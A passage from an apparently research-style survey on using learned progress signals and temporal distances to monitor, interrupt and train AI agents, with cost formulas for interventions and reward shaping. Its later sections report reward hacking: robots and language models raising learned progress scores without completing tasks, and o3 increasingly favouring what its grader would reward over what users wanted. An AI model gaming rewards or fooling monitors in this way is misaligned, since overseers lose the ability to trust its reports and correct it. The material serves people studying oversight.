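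The checkpoints have to be fixed step numbers, because "25% of the way through" depends on the run's final length. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that a published monitor had an AUROC of 0.63 at the 25% mark but only 0.57 at a fixed turn with about the same amount of the run visible. Final length alone scored 0.61. Each comparison also needs enough failures. Li and colleagues reported a result only when at least five runs that would succeed and five that would fail were still going, and a strong agent may need hundreds of attempts to fail five times.

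### What published distances have passed

No published temporal distance appears to have passed all of these tests, though several have passed some. In *RynnValue*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than 7,000 hours of recordings, mostly of robots, to predict how many seconds remain until a written instruction is complete. They then used the model's final estimate to rank failed, partial and successful attempts at the same tasks, which can't be done by recognising the task alone. The average ranking score was 0.704, compared with 0.655 for Robometer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

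The final estimate comes too late to help an overseer, and Huang and colleagues note that ranking final estimates doesn't test whether the earlier ones are accurate. They measured the average error in predicted time on unseen tasks, which kept falling as they added more kinds of training task, but they didn't compare it with a clock's error. They also shuffled the order of the video frames during training. When they left this step out, the ranking score fell from 0.704 to 0.159, because the model could use a frame's place in the sequence, and so the elapsed time, instead of the frame's content.

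*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 evaluators, including RynnValue, with a clock on 1,117 videos of real robots. The clock necessarily had a perfect correlation with time on successful runs, but it scored zero for ranking final results and for detecting lost progress. The smaller version of RynnValue scored 0.419 for ranking, so its scores clearly reflected more than elapsed time.

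RynnValue was much less reliable at detecting setbacks. When the robot lost progress, its estimate moved in the right direction about half the time, but only 15% of the setbacks it indicated were real. That 15% is only a little better than guessing, because about one in ten of the changes in the test were setbacks. Other evaluators had similar trouble. Nearly two thirds of them usually followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task on runs that lost progress or ended unfinished.

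Elapsed time can't explain the close correlation between predicted and actual steps in *ChronoSRL*'s maze experiment, because a score based only on elapsed time would have been the same for every walk. But the walks differed because some starting points were farther away, so the experiment doesn't show whether the learned distance could distinguish a good walk from a bad one that began in the same place.

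Ahn and colleagues checked only whether later moments in near-optimal walks had better values, so a clock would pass their test perfectly. *ChronoForest* (2026), a route-planning method, compared its learned distance with route costs in a reference graph for 3,655 pairs of points, and used a correction to make underestimates less likely. This comparison partly checks calibration, but it uses the graph rather than the steps an agent went on to take.

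For language models, the best evidence of calibration comes from George and colleagues' predictor of remaining proof steps, but they didn't report how well the number of steps already taken would, by itself, have predicted the number remaining.

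## What happens when people act on the signal, or train agents on it?

An accurate signal is useful to an overseer only if acting on it gives better results than leaving the agent alone. Suppose an agent is about to migrate data without a backup. Its chance of failure is only 10%, but an overseer who has it make a backup first removes the risk. Once the data are lost, failure is certain and a reminder to make a backup achieves nothing. A monitor that waited until failure was likely would always warn correctly, but too late to prevent the loss.

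Interventions can also do harm. A false alarm may interrupt a run that would have succeeded. Even when the alarm is correct, the fix may cause new damage, as when the restored file erased another person's edit.

### Recoverability depends on the intervention

Recoverability is the probability that a run can still succeed, given the time left and the interventions available. It depends partly on who or what can intervene, whereas reachability estimators account only for what the agent itself can do from a state.

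Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured recoverability by replaying simulated robot runs. Two robot-control models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, worked on tasks with a limit of 220 steps, while a program saved the complete state every 8 or 10 steps. The researchers restored 10,083 of these checkpoints and ran 128,340 alternative continuations from them. In some, the robot carried on with small random changes to its arm movements. In others, it first followed a fixed recovery script. It froze, sometimes lowered the arm and opened the gripper, then backed away before the model took over again.

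The recoverability of the state at step t is

$$V(s_t)=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} P\big(\text{success within } 220-t \text{ steps}\mid s_t,a\big),$$

where the set 𝒜 contains the available interventions, including leaving the robot alone. The researchers called a checkpoint recoverable if a cautious estimate of this probability was at least 0.5. Two successes in four continuations, for example, were not enough.

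On a harder version of the tasks, OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times. Of those failures, 14 contained a recoverable checkpoint if the robot could only carry on, and 34 did if it could also use the script. But the script did worse than carrying on when the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its movements. Of 51 failures, 50 contained a recoverable checkpoint if the robot carried on, and 43 did if it used the script. With more noise, the numbers were 51 and 41 out of 87.

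The chance to recover often ended before anything visibly went wrong. In the 14 failures that were recoverable by carrying on, the last recoverable checkpoint came at a median of step 44. In the runs where the robot later dropped an object, this checkpoint came a median of 34 steps before the drop. A progress signal that responded only to the drop would have come too late for the robot to succeed by carrying on. With the script, the last recoverable checkpoint came a median of 40 steps later, so the script might still have worked in some of these runs.

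Recoverability can also rise after it has fallen. For 20 failures, the researchers ran 32 continuations of each kind from every checkpoint. With the script, recoverability fell and later rose in 8 of the 20. A binary search therefore can't reliably find the last moment when a particular script would have worked, because whether it would work can change more than once during a run.

### How many false alarms an overseer can afford

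Suppose the only possible response to an alarm is to stop the run, reset the scene and start again. A failed run needs a reset anyway, so a correct alarm saves only the steps that the robot would have wasted. A false alarm costs a reset and a new attempt. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derive the false-alarm rate at which the savings and costs balance:

$$f^*=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{q\,c\,(T_f-t_f)}{1+c\,(t_s-T_s)+C}.$$

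They give the following values for OpenVLA-OFT on the harder tasks, with costs measured in resets:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of runs that fail | 0.1372 |
| q | Share of failures that the monitor catches | 0.879 |
| c | Cost of one step | 0.1/97 ≈ 0.00103 |
| T_f | Average length of a failed run | 220 |
| t_f | Average step of a correct alarm | 133.0 |
| t_s | Average step of a false alarm | 61.9 |
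| T_s | Average full length of the runs stopped by mistake | 116.0 |
| C | Average cost of completing a task without a monitor | 0.2972 |

A correct alarm saves 87 steps, which cost 0.090 resets. A false alarm costs 1 − 0.056 + 0.297 = 1.241 resets, about fourteen times as much. The break-even rate is therefore

$$f^* = 0.159\times\frac{0.879\times 0.0897}{1.241}\approx 0.0101.$$

The overseer can tolerate stopping about 1% of successful runs by mistake, but this monitor stopped 7.25%. Over 100 attempts, it would save about 1.1 resets through correct alarms and lose about 7.8 through false ones.

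The monitor in this calculation, called "steps since progress", only measures how long ago the robot's gripper last moved more than a centimetre between checkpoints. It does not use a learned distance. Its AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when only the early part of each run counted. Even a detector that identified every failure at the first step would need a false-alarm rate of about 3% or less.

Even when the researchers counted a reset as equal to two successful runs of median length, instead of the ten used in the calculation above, the monitor lost more than it saved. They tested four kinds of monitor, and on the harder tasks none was clearly better than never intervening. Across all the conditions, the monitors did better in 61 of 75 comparisons on standard measures of accuracy and timing, but in none of the 15 that weighed losses against savings.

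Intervening was more worthwhile when failures were common. With the weakened robots, a monitor that read the model's hidden states lowered costs in three of six tests, most where 34% of runs failed. Using the recovery script after an alarm, instead of a reset, cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but still didn't make any monitor clearly worthwhile on the harder tasks.

All the failures in these experiments were timeouts, so the only losses were time and resets. An overseer can tolerate more false alarms if failures do damage that a timely alarm would prevent. With that damage added to the formula, the movement monitor would break even if each failure it caught would otherwise have done damage equivalent to about 0.6 resets. Losing a company's database would surely do more damage than that, but the alarm would have to come before the loss to prevent it.

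### Interrupting an agent that works in text

A language-model agent may also react badly to the interruption itself. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict whether an agent would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 on tasks outside the training data, although this figure pools different tasks and may partly reflect how hard they were. When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning.

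On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, no version of the intervention improved on leaving the agent alone. With the best version, GLM-4.7's success rate stayed at 70.3% and Qwen-3-8B's fell by 2.3 points. MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 64.0% to 38.5% even with the version that worked best for it.

The effect depends on how many failing runs the intervention rescues and how many successful ones it spoils. If p is the failure rate without intervention, r the share of failures rescued and u the share of successes spoiled, the success rate changes by

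$$p\,r-(1-p)\,u.$$

Intervening therefore helps only if p is greater than u/(r + u). In a pilot on ALFWorld's household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time (p). The intervention rescued about 12% of the failures (r) and spoiled about 56% of the successes (u), so it would help only if the failure rate was above 82%, which it was. In the full test, the best version raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. However, a company is unlikely to rely on an agent that fails nine times in ten for long jobs.

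Better prediction would not have helped much. Vasudev and colleagues estimated the most it could add by counting only the effect of interventions on HotpotQA runs that would otherwise have failed, and success rose by 4.0 to 7.7 points. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have gained 6.7 to 11.0 points. This works for answering questions, but tasks such as migrating a live database can't simply be run twice.

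Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was already about to succeed. After one action was undone, the agent often abandoned a correct answer and started an unnecessary search. Forbidding interventions until after step 5 gave Qwen-3-8B a 53% success rate, close to the 54% it reached with the trained predictor at its best threshold. Both were below the 57% it reached alone. The robot experiments suggest the opposite timing, since the robots' chances of recovery often ended early. An overseer therefore can't apply a timing rule from one kind of agent to another. Vasudev and colleagues recommend first measuring p, r and u in a pilot of about 50 tasks.

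### Predicting whether an intervention will help

A monitor can directly learn the value of intervening. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed ALFWorld runs up to a chosen point, then tried letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, and quitting, each from the same state. They scored each outcome by whether the task succeeded, minus penalties for the steps and the handover, with quitting scored as zero. The regret of a decision is the best of the three scores minus the score of the option chosen.

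They then trained two versions of a monitor with the same inputs, type of model and method for turning its output into a decision. The version trained to predict failure had an average regret of 0.51, while the one trained to predict the value of handing over had an average regret of 0.09. Predicting the values of both continuing and handing over reduced it further, to 0.07.

Failure predictions did badly because they don't separate runs that an expert could rescue from runs that nobody could. Among states with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over to the expert was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%. Making the probabilities more accurate didn't help, because it left the states in the same order. In one test, recalibrating the agent's confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left the regret unchanged.

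These comparisons used an idealised expert, but the advantage persisted with a real one. On 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 taking over, a controller trained on the outcomes of interventions handed over 35% of runs and succeeded on 45%. A controller that relied on predicted failure handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. Part of the improvement may have come from better decisions about when to quit, which the experiment doesn't separate from better handovers. The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks, where the only intervention was to have the model check its own answer.

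The method needs an environment in which researchers can return to an earlier state, and collecting the alternative outcomes roughly doubled the resources needed to gather data. It could still guide the design of a more useful temporal distance. A behavioural distance predicts how long the agent will take if it carries on. Researchers could learn a second distance from runs in which somebody intervened at the same point, and the difference between the two would estimate how much time an intervention saves. Each distance would still need a separate probability of success. None of these studies tests this approach for temporal distances.

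### Rewarding progress without changing the best policy

Developers can also use a progress signal to train the agent. On a long task, a reward that comes only at the end gives the agent little to learn from, and a progress signal could reward it at every step. But the agent may learn to collect the extra reward instead of finishing the task. In a 1998 case, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle got extra reward for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward again on every lap.

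Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace such failures to the form of the extra reward. Their remedy, potential-based shaping, gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the ordinary reward when the agent moves from s to s′. Over a run of T steps, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel:

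$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

As the run gets longer, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. The total extra reward then depends only on where the agent started, so it can't make one policy better than another.

A temporal distance provides a natural potential, Φ(s) = −d(s, g). In the data migration with γ = 0.9, the three careful steps earn 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, for a discounted total of 1.2 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 3. Skipping the backup and getting lucky earns 2.1 and then 1.0, for the same discounted total of 2.1 + 0.9 = 3.

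The agent even gets the same total for losing the data. The correct distance from Lost is infinite, which the formula can't use, so suppose the program gives Lost a potential of −10. Moving there earns −6, and each step spent there afterwards earns 1. Those later rewards add up to 9 after discounting, so the total is again 3. The agent therefore has to learn to protect the data through the ordinary reward, because the extra reward gives it no incentive to do so.

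The guarantee has several conditions. The potential has to be finite, and the formula has to use the same discount factor as the training. A state must have the same potential when the agent arrives as when it leaves, or the terms don't cancel. If runs can end early, the program has to set the final potential to zero, because otherwise the total depends on where the run stopped. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, without further assumptions about the task, any extra reward that isn't a difference of potentials may change the best policy. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant is harmless too.)

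Errors in the potential are less serious than errors in an ordinary reward. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given extra rewards based on the potential makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential built into its initial value estimates. The potential is therefore a first guess that experience can correct. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) argues that mistakes in a learned potential slow training without worsening the best policy. *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (2026) applies the idea more directly, using a vision-language model's progress estimates only to initialise the value function, during the first 200,000 of 50 million training steps.

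The guarantee covers the best policy, which training may never find. It also requires an ordinary reward that correctly identifies success. Without one, every policy gets the same total reward, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

### How agents exploit learned progress rewards

Only some current methods follow the formula. *Event2Reward* (2026) does, adding the discounted difference between successive progress estimates to the environment's reward. *Not All Actions Contribute Equally* (2026) instead rewards the drop in estimated distance without the discount factor and adds a bonus for success.

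The missing discount factor may look like a detail, but Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, prove that it changes what the agent is trained to do. If the reward is the plain change in progress and training discounts later rewards, the total over a long run is

$$(1-\gamma)\big[\Phi(s_1)+\gamma\,\Phi(s_2)+\gamma^2\,\Phi(s_3)+\dots\big]-\Phi(s_0).$$

The agent therefore gets more reward by spending time in states with high estimated progress. Suppose a robot has reached an estimated progress of 0.9 and the last step is a difficult insertion. If it fails, progress falls to 0.3 and takes ten steps to regain. With γ = 0.99, the robot loses 0.6 at once and later regains only 0.54 after discounting, a net loss of 0.06. If it waits at 0.9 instead, it loses nothing. Potential-based shaping removes this advantage by subtracting 0.009 from the robot's reward for every step it waits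 there.

Tan and colleagues found this behaviour in real robots. Those trained without potential-based shaping reached "good enough" states and stayed there. Average success across three tasks was 41.3% without shaping and 85.0% with it.

However, the method counts a task as complete when estimated progress reaches 0.95, so that nobody has to watch the robot. The same model supplies both the potential and the success reward, and the guarantee doesn't protect against errors in that reward. A robot that found a way to look 95% finished would get the full reward. As an optional safeguard, the method can estimate progress once from the starting state and once from the goal, and largely ignore a new estimate when the two disagree.

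Experiments that compare estimated progress with true success provide direct evidence of exploitation. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained robots on 40 tasks, starting from random movements, with a model's estimate of progress as the only reward. When GPT-5 estimated progress, the robots reached at least 50% success on 7 tasks; with Gemini 3 Pro, they did so on 5. In most of the failures with these two models, the robots found behaviour that raised the estimate without completing the task.

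Schroeder and colleagues' own judge, SOLE-R1, led to at least 50% success on 24 tasks. When it failed, it was usually because its estimates were too flat or noisy to learn from, though they generally still showed the task as unfinished. SOLE-R1 was trained on both imperfect and expert runs. When the researchers trained a version only on expert videos, some played backwards, agents exploited it substantially more, because it gave high scores to states that merely looked close to the goal. Liu and colleagues warn of the same problem with predictors trained only on successful demonstrations, because an agent that is still learning gets into situations that no demonstration contains, and the predictor may overrate them.

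SOLE-R1 also shows that a progress reward can be useful without potential-based shaping. Schroeder and colleagues tried shaping but found that rewarding the progress estimate itself was sufficient. With a perfect estimate, the agent could earn the most reward by reaching the goal and staying there, so the method depends heavily on the estimate being accurate near the end of a task.

An agent can also exploit a judge that detects only success. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to assemble a nut, using a vision-language model to judge whether the task was complete. The model often classified the task as complete too early, for example while the robot was still picking up the part. The reward from the judge rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

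Similar problems arise when developers train language models with a score for each step of their reasoning. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes work that found that adding up the scores was a main cause of models exploiting them. A model can increase the sum by writing more steps that score well. Valuing each step by the lowest score still to come substantially reduced the problem. These scores rate the quality of steps rather than estimating the distance to a goal.

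### What the signal is worth after training

Training an agent on a signal can make the signal useless for monitoring that agent, even if the agent gets better at its task. Suppose that 50 of 100 runs succeed before training. Of these, 45 end with a progress estimate near 1, as do 5 of the failed runs, so a high final estimate is right 90% of the time. After training, 60 of 100 runs succeed, but 57 of the successful runs and 38 of the 40 failed ones end with an estimate near 1. A high final estimate is now right in 57 of 95 cases, or 60%, which is no better than assuming that every run succeeds.

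The agent doesn't have to know about the monitor for this to happen, since training reinforces whatever raises the score. A language model might also work out what the monitor looks for. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that as OpenAI's o3 went through reinforcement learning without safety training, it increasingly chose what it believed its grader would reward over what users or developers wanted. They count a monitor of a deployed model as a kind of grader.

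A higher success rate wouldn't rule this out, because a reward can improve an agent without measuring progress faithfully (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, 2026). Developers could keep a second monitor out of training, but it might make the same errors as the first. When Schroeder and colleagues reviewed recordings from their experiments, they found that every judge made the same three kinds of error: missing brief events, misreading objects that were partly out of view, and giving credit to scenes that only looked nearly finished. An agent that has learned to exploit one judge's errors may therefore mislead another.

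The most direct check is to compare estimated progress with true outcomes on new runs, and to repeat the comparison as training continues. In the nut-assembly experiment, this comparison immediately showed that the rising reward did not reflect real progress. The simulator could detect whether the nut was in place, but for most text-based agent work, someone would have to inspect a sample of finished runs.
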